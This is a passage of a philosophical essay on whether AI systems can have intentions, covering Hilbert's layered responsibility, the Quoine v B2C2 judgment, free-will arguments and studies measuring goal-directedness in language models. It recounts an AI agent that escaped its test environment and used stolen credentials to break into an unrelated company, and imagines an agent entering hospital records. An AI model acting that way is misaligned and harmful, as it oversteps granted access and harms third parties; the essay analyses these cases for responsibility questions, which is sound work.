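A locksmith gives a key its shape directly, while nobody chooses the weights of a neural network one by one. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, which the communication scholar Martin Hilbert published in October 2026, argues that human intentions determine what such systems do all the same. Hilbert wants to know who should answer for the harm that AI causes, and he distinguishes five layers of human choices. For the loan network they would be roughly these:

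- **Objective:** someone at the bank decides what counts as an error and how serious each error is.
- **Training:** developers choose the past requests the network learns from, and the design of the network.
- **Deployment:** the bank decides which customers will use it and what safeguards to add.
- **Use:** a customer types in 8 thousand.
- **Oversight:** the people who run and use the network watch for harm and correct it.

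The choice of objective can explain results that nobody wanted. In one of Hilbert's cases, the designers of a health-care algorithm used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, which skewed access to care against Black patients. The designers acted without malice, but the outcome resulted from their choice.

Hilbert also has an answer for systems with random outputs. The maker of a die with only one side knows how it will land. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the probabilities but not the result of any roll. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row would cause some damage. The chance of this in five rolls is

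6 × (1/6)⁵ = (1/6)⁴ ≈ 0.08 percent.

Hilbert puts the chance of such a run at 0.01 percent, which is about right for one particular number chosen in advance. The die's maker didn't intend any such run but could have foreseen it, and might owe the user a warning. Hilbert treats a language model as a die with an astronomical number of sides. Its makers are responsible for the probabilities they gave it and for the risks they should have known about, even though they never chose a particular sentence. This gives the derived view an advantage over the strong determinism definition, under which a model that samples cannot intend its sentences.

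Hilbert goes further and claims that the output embodies a collection of human intentions *rather than* expressing the machine's own. The layers show that human choices lie behind every output, but that doesn't establish this claim. As the soldier's case shows, an action can reflect other people's intentions and still be intentional on the part of whoever performs it. Hilbert likens developers to parents, and a learning system to an employee whose manager sets her objectives, but children and employees have intentions of their own, however much others have shaped them.

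Part of the claim is a matter of definition. Hilbert uses "goal" for what an objective function encodes and "intention" for the human act of choosing that goal and endorsing it. Under these definitions, no machine can have an intention, but we haven't learned anything about machines. We would still need to find out whether some of them have states that aim at an outcome and guide what they do.

Hilbert describes the hardest case for the claim. Operators switched off the safety controls on an AI agent and told it to score well on a test of hacking ability. The agent escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of an unrelated company, taking about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. Hilbert traces this to the operators, who chose the goal and removed the controls, and quotes Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to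 their chosen ends. But here the agent found and took the means to an end the operators chose. If Anscombe's principle applies to the break-in at all, it seems to apply to the agent. Otherwise, nobody intended the steps of a long and well-organised break-in.

Hilbert can reply that people can be liable for a particular harm that no one intended, as long as that kind of harm was foreseeable. That seems right, and it is a good reason to hold the operators responsible, but it doesn't show who intended what.

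Hilbert allows that the chain of human intention would break if a system replaced its own objectives with goals that no human input could explain, but he says no existing system can do this. On his view, a model that gets its reward signal from another model only has a longer chain behind it. This is a very high standard for having intentions of one's own, since few people could show that their goals owe nothing to their parents, teachers or employers. We can still accept his conclusion about the handwritten loan tree, because the bank's purposes and the programmer's two questions fully explain the refusal without any intention of the tree's own. The hacking agent is different, because the answer there depends partly on whether learning can give a system aims that nobody chose for it.

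### Whose state of mind counts in court

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind lies behind a program's actions. The case concerned thirteen trades between computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. After a change of passwords in April 2017, Quoine failed to update its own pricing program, which lost contact with outside markets. The exchange's software then force-closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed ether, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer. A program belonging to a trading firm, B2C2, had set that price at about 10 bitcoin for one ether, some 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

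Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, such a mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, or in some circumstances if it ought to have known. But no human on either side knew about the trades until they were over, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it would "always produce precisely the same output given the same input". Such a program can generally do only what its programmer has set it to do, so the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether he had set the price when he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit that mistake. The law firm WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral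 Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* points out that the trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, while the Court of Appeal also considered what he knew from then until the contract was made.

The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. His program worked out its prices from other people's orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin in case there were too few orders. The trial judge found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened, and that he thought a sale at this price unlikely. The majority accepted these findings, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

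This is an example of the derived view, and it uses determinism in almost the opposite way from the determinism definition. Under that definition, B2C2's program intended to offer ether at 10 bitcoin because it always would in those conditions. The court treated the same regularity as a reason to consider Boonen rather than the program.

The judgment gives this view only limited support, however, because the majority wrote mostly about knowledge. They were deciding whose knowledge the law should attribute to a company, not whether a program can intend anything. The trial judge, whom the judgment quotes, did mention intention. He said that if the intention behind a kitchen blender's operation matters, we should look to the person who put in the ingredients and started it, and that for trading software we should look to the programmer.

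The Singapore Court of Appeal also described a deterministic program as one that cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions. It presented this as a restatement of its first description, but the bank's trained network fits only the first. The network is deterministic, but no programmer wrote down what it should do with 8 thousand, so asking why the programmer chose that output may not yield an answer. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

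One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance and the majority disagreed about how to take a human mind into account, but none of them looked for the relevant knowledge in the software.

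In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay think the law could go further and treat some of what AI systems do as intentional. They argue that intent in law has never depended only on what someone is actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and said afterwards that he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a real offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' mental states to them.

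The philosopher John Searle held that computers have at most derived intentionality. Gervais and Nay argue that this makes little difference in court, because the law never required intent to be original. They say an AI system should not be a legal person, but they treat whether a court should consider its conduct intentional for a particular purpose as a separate question. If a court does consider it intentional, the people or companies behind the system are still responsible.

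They also ran an experiment to see whether an AI agent behaves in ways that courts usually treat as evidence of purpose. In fifty trials, they told it to build a small web server with a login system and sabotaged its work with four kinds of failure, including missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different task. When a command failed, it usually tried another approach and rarely just repeated the command. It succeeded more often when it faced all four kinds of failure at once than when the obstacles were mild, apparently because it then abandoned its original tools altogether.

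Courts regard this sort of persistence as evidence of purpose in people. It also differs from the constancy of the loan program, which has no other way to reach its goal, if it has one. But the experiment can't show whether the purpose was the agent's own, because the experimenters set the task, and an agent whose aim was merely derived from theirs could have persisted just as firmly.

Suppose the bank replaced its loan program with an agent of this kind and told it to keep losses low, and the agent got into a hospital's records to refuse loans to people who were ill. If nobody at the bank foresaw this or had reason to, a court examining the programmer's state of mind might find nothing to blame. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the court could call the intrusion intentional and hold the bank responsible without deciding whether the agent really intended anything.

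## The view that intention requires the freedom to do otherwise

Johnson thinks a computer cannot intend to act, because an intention to act comes from an agent's freedom. If she is right, the loan program's regularity, which the determinism definition treats as its intention, is evidence that it has none. The program can only refuse a loan of 8 thousand, whereas a clerk who refuses one could have approved it.

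### Two men with the same beliefs and desires

In Johnson's example, John believes that Mary is about to do something reprehensible and wants to stop her. He picks up a gun and shoots. Jack has exactly the same beliefs and desires, and he also sees a gun at hand, but he doesn't shoot. Johnson says that John has an "intending to act" that Jack lacks, and that John formed it and Jack didn't because each was free to choose.

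The example makes a good case that an intention is more than beliefs and desires. It doesn't show that intentions come from freedom, because there are more ordinary explanations. Jack may be more timid, or he may need a stronger desire before he acts. Two programs with the same data and goal could also differ in this way if one had a higher threshold for acting.

To exclude such explanations, Johnson would have to say that the two men were alike in every respect until the moment of choice. But then nothing about John explains why he was the one who shot. She more or less accepts this. She calls human behaviour non-deterministic and "somewhat mysterious", and thinks we could not hold anyone accountable if it were otherwise.

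If freedom means not being deterministic, a non-deterministic computer might be free. Johnson considers this suggestion, which its supporters illustrate with neural networks that learn to behave in ways their programmers can't follow. Such a network might have something like a "noumenal realm", Kant's term for reality as it is in itself, beyond anything we can observe. Kant placed human freedom there. Johnson replies that these computers might be free in some sense, but not as humans are. She then retreats to the weaker claim that we can't know whether humans and computers are non-deterministic in the same way, because they have different kinds of bodies.

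The suggestion is mistaken about neural networks, because the bank's trained network always refuses 8 thousand, no matter how little anyone understands its weights. But Johnson's reply is also flawed, because our not knowing what goes on in computers can't support a conclusion as strong as hers, that they can never be moral agents.

The philosopher Helen Steward has a less mysterious version of the view. According to List (2023) in *Agential possibilities*, she holds that to act is to settle something that was still open. When someone chooses coffee over tea, what she would drink was not fixed until she chose. In a deterministic universe, everything would be fixed from the start, so there would be no agents. The loan program seems to settle nothing, because the programmer settled the outcome of every request for 8 thousand when he typed the upper limit. But if the universe is deterministic,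 the clerk settles nothing either, so Steward's view separates the clerk from the program only if the universe is not deterministic. Physicists have not established whether it is.

Even an open future might not be enough. List imagines that a random physical event in someone's brain leads her to choose coffee. Her choice was open beforehand, but it looks like something that happened to her. Philosophers call this the luck problem.

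Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, comes close to treating chance as the source of freedom. On his definition, an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately make another at random. A programmer could give the loan program this ability in a few lines. The program would calculate that it should refuse 8 thousand, then draw a random number and perhaps approve the loan after all. The bank would probably treat this as a fault, and it is hard to believe that the program would now mean its answers when it hadn't before.

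### What a random selection lacks

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, explains in more detail why randomness doesn't amount to choice. The paper is about moral responsibility, and it deals with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
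3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers lack both intrinsic intentionality and that capacity, so they lack free will.
5. So transformers are not morally responsible.

To support the first step, Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed himself to a course of action, however bad, and must answer for it.

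Intrinsic intentionality, in the second step, means that what a state is about doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. A woman who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" when there isn't one is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning but hasn't made a mistake, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Owning an action is a further requirement. Someone who intends to keep a promise can tell later whether she has kept it, and can stand by the commitment or disown it.

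The fourth step covers sampling, and the paper's claim here is that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Suppose the bank replaces its loan program with a language model that gives "refuse" a probability of 70 percent and "approve" 30 percent for a request of 8 thousand. A customer asks three times and gets two refusals and then an approval. In Keshet's view, the model has not changed its mind, because it never decided anything. Drawing a word from a distribution involves neither weighing the alternatives nor committing to one of them.

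Keshet extends this to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several candidate answers before giving one. They select an answer by likelihood, agreement among the candidates or an external score. Keshet denies that this is deliberation, since the model doesn't recognise any candidate as supported by better reasons.

The point about sampling seems right, but it shows only that sampling doesn't *make* something a choice. A system that makes choices could still have some randomness. The argument depends mostly on the claim that transformers have no meanings or commitments of their own, and the support for that is more debatable. Keshet relies partly on the fact that training teaches a model to predict the next word in human text, without using any text the model has sampled itself. That describes the first stage of training. Developers now usually add reinforcement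 learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever gets a high score.

Keshet also points out that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. People do this too, and a user could show a model both statements and ask it to reconcile them. Keshet would presumably call the model's answer another imitation of reasoning. But then no output could count as evidence of commitment, and the argument depends entirely on what happens inside the model.

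Responsibility also requires more than intention. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks that great apes plausibly pursue goals, choose between options and control what they do, but largely lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. An ape that reaches for fruit surely intends to get it. So a language model could fail Keshet's test for responsibility and still have intentions.

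Keshet doesn't count determinism against machines, and says that free will depends on ownership and responsiveness to reasons, not on indeterminism. If the bank switched off sampling and its model refused 8 thousand every time, Keshet's verdict on the model would be the same.

### Breaking a tie by willing a reason

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, look for freedom more narrowly, in choices that an agent's reasons don't settle. They take their account from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone choosing between careers as a trapeze artist and as a philosopher. She has examined every consideration and finds the two equally good. She could toss a coin, but the choice seems too important for that. She could go through her reasons again. Or she could *will* something to be her reason, such as her secret love of sequins, and so commit herself to one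 of the options. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason, because it gets its force from an act of will.

Ties are common in AI systems that combine several neural networks and let them vote. Suppose ten networks examine a photograph, and five vote for "dog" and five for "cat". Swanepoel and Corks describe four ways of breaking the tie:

- **Logic:** the system picks whichever animal was more common in its training pictures.
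- **Mathematics:** it compares how confident the networks are, or finds the known picture most like this one.
- **Arbitrary factors:** it picks, say, the option with the lowest number in the program's code.
- **Randomness:** it generates random numbers and lets them decide.

The third method gives the same result every time and the fourth doesn't, but Swanepoel and Corks consider neither good enough for an important decision. In their example, a human manager choosing between two equally good job candidates might decide to make one candidate's membership of a debate club her reason for hiring that person. An observer may think this arbitrary, but she has made it her reason. They accept that the first two methods resemble the way people weigh considerations, but argue that current AI still can't will a reason into being.

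The manager may not be able to do so either. Suppose the other candidate belongs to a chess club. If the manager made debating her reason instead of chess because she has always admired debaters, she already had a reason and the tie wasn't complete. If nothing explains why she picked debating, her choice looks a lot like the random method with a justification added afterwards.

Chang could answthat willing a reason differs from picking at random because it involves commitment. The woman who joins the circus for the sequins comes to care about them, and helps make herself a certain kind of person. This seems to be a real difference, but a program could also store the consideration that broke a tie and give it more weight in later decisions. Swanepoel and Corks would probably object that the program has no "I" to do the committing, which returns to Baker's requirement of a first-person perspective.

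The argument doesn't apply to the loan program's refusals, because a rule that gives one answer for each sum never produces a tie. People rarely face perfect ties either, yet they act intentionally all day. Swanepoel and Corks present the willing of reasons as one of several hallmarks of agency, and they set determinism aside as beyond their scope.

### List's alternatives at the level of the agent

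Compatibilists hold that freedom and determinism can both be real. In a recent survey that List cites, almost 60 percent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Many of them give up the idea that a free agent must be able to do otherwise. List keeps it, so his position is a useful test of the view that a fixed response excludes intention. He sets three conditions for free will:

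- **Intentional agency:** the agent pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

List illustrates the third condition with the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention makes the difference if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised his arm with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. A description of every neuron in his brain would be too detailed to identify what made the difference, since he could have had the same intention with some neurons in a different state.

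The second condition is the hard one to square with determinism. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the world. Suppose a woman in a café is about to order coffee or tea. Let *a* and *b* be two complete physical states that she and her surroundings might be in, differing only in the position of a few molecules. The laws of physics are deterministic and lead from *a* to *c*, and from *b* to *d*. A function σ gives the psychological state that corresponds to each physical state:

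σ(*a*) = σ(*b*) = undecided, σ(*c*) = orders coffee, σ(*d*) = orders tea.

At the physical level there are two possible histories, *a* → *c* and *b* → *d*, and neither branches. At the psychological level, "undecided" can lead to coffee or to tea. So the same world is deterministic under the physical description and indeterministic under the psychological one.

List thinks the psychological description is the right one for deciding what the woman can do, because our best theories of human behaviour work at that level. When political scientists explain why people voted for one party rather than another, they assume the voters could have chosen differently. He also denies that a free choice has to be hard to predict. His friends know he will order a soft drink whenever he goes to a restaurant, because he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses it.

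*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) objects that List gets his alternatives by leaving things out. It builds on the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, which says that if determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do. Nobody has any choice about either, so nobody has any choice about what they do. In the café, if the woman was in fact in state *a*, she was going to order coffee. She could have ordered tea only if the past or the laws had been different. Other compatibilists openly accept that free agents can act in ways that would require this, and try to defend it. According to the paper, List needs the same assumption but doesn't admit it. Gebharter's *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (2019) also argues that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agent's level, using a probabilistic model built on List's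 own assumptions.

This objection is strong if being able to do otherwise means being able to do so given exactly the same physical past. List could reply that we rarely mean that when we say someone could have ordered tea. But he also needs a reason to choose one coarse description over another, because almost anything has alternatives if we describe it vaguely enough. A tossed coin described only as "in the air" can land either way, and the loan program described only as "having received a request" can approve or refuse.

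List answers that we should credit a system with choices only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. His example is a chess computer that considers every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. We could describe this as choosing or, equally well, as a function that maps each board position to the next, so he sees no need to credit the computer with free will. He says the same about a thermostat.

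The loan program also fails this test, since its two limits explain every answer it gives. The trained network fails too, because the bank's rule still describes its behaviour perfectly, even though its weights may be unintelligible. For List, then, both versions lack free will because they are too simple to need an explanation in terms of choices, not because they are deterministic.

A more complex system, such as a self-driving car, might pass. A record of the operations in its circuits wouldn't explain why it went through a junction rather than stopping. If the best explanation refers to what the car represented and what it was trying to achieve, List would count that as evidence that it made a choice, even if every operation was deterministic. He doesn't claim that any current system meets all three conditions. Martela, a researcher at Aalto University, has used them to argue that some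 agents built on language models already have what he calls functional free will.

### Fixed output or chance

If a program's input includes everything that affects its answer, including its memory and the seed for its random numbers, then either the same input always produces the same output or chance sometimes makes the difference. If a fixed output rules out intention because nothing else could have happened, and a random output rules it out because the program didn't determine what happened, then no program could have an intention.

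The same reasoning applies to the clerk. Either the state of his brain and surroundings fixed his refusal, or chance played some part in it. If both possibilities exclude intention, he didn't intend to refuse the loan, and nobody has ever intended anything. But people do have intentions, so at least one possibility must be compatible with intention. Combining fixed and random steps doesn't help, because if neither kind can be the agent's doing, it is hard to see how a sequence of both could be.

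The claim that a fixed output excludes intention is the easier one to give up. Martin Luther, when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms, is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other". The philosopher Daniel Dennett cites this as a free act by someone who could not have acted otherwise. List thinks Luther could have given in, though only by abandoning his values. Their disagreement hardly matters for intention, because Luther certainly meant to stand firm even if he could not have given in.

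Defenders of the view could instead appeal to agent-causation, the theory that agents themselves, rather than events or states inside them, cause some actions. John's shot would then be neither the inevitable result of his beliefs and desires nor an accident, because John himself caused it. Agent-causation fits what Johnson says about choice better than randomness does.

But agent-causation doesn't explain why John fired and Jack didn't. If the two men were alike in every other way, "John caused it" only repeats what we wanted to understand. The theory also gives us no way to tell whether a machine could be an agent-cause. And it doesn't clearly make determinism a threat. The philosopher Ned Markosian, whom *No Easy Compatibilism* discusses and criticises, uses agent-causation to argue that free will and determinism are compatible.

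The view can therefore be defended by appealing to a third kind of cause, but its original evidence then no longer supports it. A defender may still say that the loan program intends nothing because it isn't the true source of its refusals. But he would have to say the same about a version that refused at random, so the fact that the program always refuses 8 thousand would no longer be a reason for either verdict.

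## The view that intention is a pattern that helps predict behaviour

A chess player can ask what a computer opponent is trying to do without knowing whether its replies are fixed or partly random. On a view that goes back to Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), a machine has beliefs and aims in the sense that matters if we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing them to it. Dennett capitalised "Intentional" to show that he meant the philosophical sense of being about something, not doing something on purpose. But he counted intentions among the states we attribute to such a system, so his view also bears on when a machine intends to do something.

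### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett describes three ways, which he calls stances, to predict how a chess program will reply to a move.

To predict a computer's reply from the physical stance, we would start from its exact physical state and apply the laws of nature, tracing the energy of our keystroke through the circuits until the reply came out. Dennett thought this would work in principle but be far too laborious to be practical. We do take the physical stance when something goes wrong, for instance when we predict that the computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

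From the design stance, we would predict the computer's behaviour by reading its program and carrying out the instructions ourselves. We could ignore what the computer is made of, and our prediction would be right as long as nothing malfunctioned. But in 1971 Dennett already thought that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

From the intentional stance, we ignore the program's instructions as well. We assume that the program wants to win, consider what information it has, and look for the best move it could make. If it has information about our weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, we can expect it to take advantage of that. Such predictions are riskier than the others because they fail if the program has a flaw that stops it from finding the best move, or if we can't find that move ourselves.

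Dennett regarded the choice between stances as practical. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. He added that the intentional stance works whatever the computer is made of, whether or not it is conscious, and regardless of "the determinacy or indeterminacy" of its operations. On this view, a program that always gives the same reply and one that picks at random between two equally good moves can both be trying to win, whereas on the strong form of the determinism definition only the first could intend its move.

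### What a goal adds to the loan rule

Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when a system is well designed for some end and the other two stances are impractical. A discussion of Zack_M_Davis's essay *Algorithmic Intent* (2020) produced a sharper version of this condition. The essay attributes intent to anything that systematically selects actions leading to outcomes that rank high on some scale of preference. One reader objected that, by this definition, a man with pale skin intends to get more vitamin D from the sun, even if he has never heard of vitamin D. Another, Said Achmiz, replied that we should speak of intent only where crediting a system with a goal makes the description of its behaviour much shorter, and that this isn't so for skin colour.

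Under this criterion, treating the system as having beliefs and aims must predict its behaviour well and also capture something that simpler descriptions miss. The loan program fails the second requirement, because "it approves sums between 3 and 7 thousand" already predicts every answer it gives. Adding that it wants to protect the bank from bad debts could mislead us. Someone who cared only about bad debts might lend 2 thousand, since the bank would have less to lose, but the program refuses. We could change the supposed aim to "it wants to lend only sums between 3 and 7 thousand", but that only restates the rule.

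On this view, neither the handwritten nor the trained version intends to refuse 8 thousand. As with List's test for choices, they fail because their behaviour is simple, not because it is deterministic. Even a fully deterministic program might count as having an intention if it weighed hundreds of facts about each customer, because "It is trying to avoid people who won't repay" might predict its answers better than any rule a person could write down.

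### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a system as a "device" by giving its mapping from inputs to outputs, possibly with some randomness, and as an "agent" by giving the goal it pursues. The determinism definition calls this mapping the machine's intention, but here the mapping belongs to the device description, which we accept when describing the system by a goal doesn't help.

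In their informal examples, if we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a curve, and Newton's laws already do that. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is colder than the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program for the board game go, contains a neural network that can play well by reacting to the position, without looking ahead. A description of that network as a device would consist mostly of a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. So a system that only reacts can still be easier to understand as an agent.

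To compare the two hypotheses, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and *G* its probability if the system is an agent. If both hypotheses were equally likely at the start, then:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it. There are 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, which makes 4²⁴, or more than 10¹⁴, possible fixed rules. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the four balloons but sometimes makes a mistake. *D* is an average over all the rules, and *G* is an average over all the goals.

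In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The negative logarithm of the probability of this behaviour was 18.16 under the device hypothesis and 11.31 under the agent hypothesis, and a lower number means a better prediction. The agent hypothesis made the behaviour about 944 times more probable (e^(18.16 − 11.31)). When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the figures were 18.01 for the device hypothesis and 37.48 for the agent hypothesis, so the device hypothesis made that behaviour more than 250 million times more probable.

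The result can depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer includes. In another run, the triangle headed towards one balloon, then turned and went to another. The device hypothesis scored 64.5. The hypothesis of an agent with a single lasting goal did worse, at 92.1, but that of an agent that could change goals did much better, at 30.3. Orseau and colleagues also count a triangle that follows the walls as a device, although they admit that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals they considered, so the agent hypothesis was unlikely to fit this behaviour well.

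### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable it is that a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how strongly its behaviour points to a goal. In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on the cheese is then "towards it, with probability 0.8", and the score is the improvement of this prediction over a blind guess:

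0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that wanders at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the cheese's position is just as useful for predicting where that mouse goes.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that any such measure has to exclude a trivial case, because every deterministic system gets the highest possible score if its goal can be to produce exactly the outputs it does produce. For example, the loan program's goal could be to answer "refuse" to 8 thousand, "approve" to 5 thousand, and so on through the whole of f. This supposed goal predicts every answer, so the program would score 0.69 on each request, as high as the mouse that never misses the cheese. They avoid the problem by measuring only goals that concern something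 other than the system's own outputs, such as whether the mouse ends up with the cheese.

If a machine's behaviour is fixed, we can always make up a goal that fits it perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the machine has that goal. This is a serious problem for the definition that counts software as intentional if it gives the same output for the same input.

A system can also pursue a goal and be bad at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability by asking how fully a model uses the skills it has. Their measure is

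(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result).

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using height measurements that were often off by about a tenth. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that a model could average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and that its towers actually average 16 cm. The model would score 0.5, because 16 cm is halfway between the other two averages. To find out how carefully a model can measure, the researchers gave it a separate test in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of the same size while building.

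They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall.

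More recent models may do much better, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The ranking of the models is more informative because it stayed roughly the same across the four main tasks, as expected if goal-directedness were a lasting trait. However, the test covers only goals stated in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following another aim from its training, such as keeping its answers short, and would then get a low score for pursuing the wrong goal.

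Dennett's stance credits systems with beliefs, which can be false, as well as goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of both. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B grids in text form, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and had it find its way to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. Saying that the model wanted to reach the goal square therefore described most of its behaviour, but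 did not account for its moves towards the useless key.

The researchers also trained a second, small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. About 70 to 75 percent of the squares in these maps were correct. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. A person makes the same kind of mistake by walking to where a station used to be. Some of the matches are probably luck, because there are only four possible moves. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did. When the researchers altered the internal activity directly, only very broad changes affected the model's choices, so they have not shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

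### Whether the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a particular formal model fits a system. They imagine MacDermott's mouse in a grid with no cheese. No route is then better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese gets the same score as one wandering aimlessly.

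This is a good objection to the measure, but not to Dennett's view. Someone can search her whole house for keys that are at the office, and we can predict where she will look next because we know what she believes. The measure fails because it compares the mouse's behaviour with where the cheese is rather than where the mouse believes it is.

Their question about how finely to state a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to eat. All three aims predict the same run. We could swap the cheese for bread, but we would still have to ask whether any bread would do, and whether the mouse would also come for it tomorrow. We can't test every difference, so an observer has to decide which ones matter. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculations quickly become unmanageable when there are several agents. If one mouse sees another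 moving away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

Usefulness also depends on what else the observer knows. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates this with superintelligent Martians who can predict everything we do from the laws of physics. They would not need to credit us with beliefs and aims, but it would be absurd to conclude that we have none.

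Dennett later answered this kind of worry by insisting that the patterns are real. According to jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), he held that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that we can detect only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts. Suppose a woman buys coffee on her way to work every day, and walks to the next café when her usual one is closed. "She wants coffee" predicts both with very little calculation. The Martians could do without this short description, but it would work for them too, because its success depends on how the woman behaves and not on whether they need it.

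That seems a good answer to the charge that intentions are merely invented. But it doesn't settle which description to prefer when several fit, as with the mouse and the cheese. It also doesn't support calling the loan program intentional, since the real pattern in its behaviour is the bank's rule.

### Predicting what a system will do in new settings

In a comment on jbkjr's post, Shah raised a different problem. People who argue that AI is dangerous often say that a system will do something harmful and new because it is pursuing the wrong goal. But if having a goal means only that the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour so far, we still need a reason to expect the stance to work in situations nobody has observed. Shah thought that this reason had to come from elsewhere, for instance from how the system works inside. jbkjr replied that we could require a description to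 hold in new situations too, but agreed that finding such a description would require further assumptions. Shah accepted this.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a version of Shah's point. They assume that an AI system is competent and always chooses what it expects to work best, given its world model, which is its picture of what causes what. Even then, its past behaviour may not settle what it will do next. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and knows exactly how well each works in ordinary patients. It then meets patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Two different world models fit all the earlier data, including how blood pressure and recovery go together, but they imply the following rates of success:

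| Treatment | Ordinary patients, either model | Patients on the second drug, first model | Patients on the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
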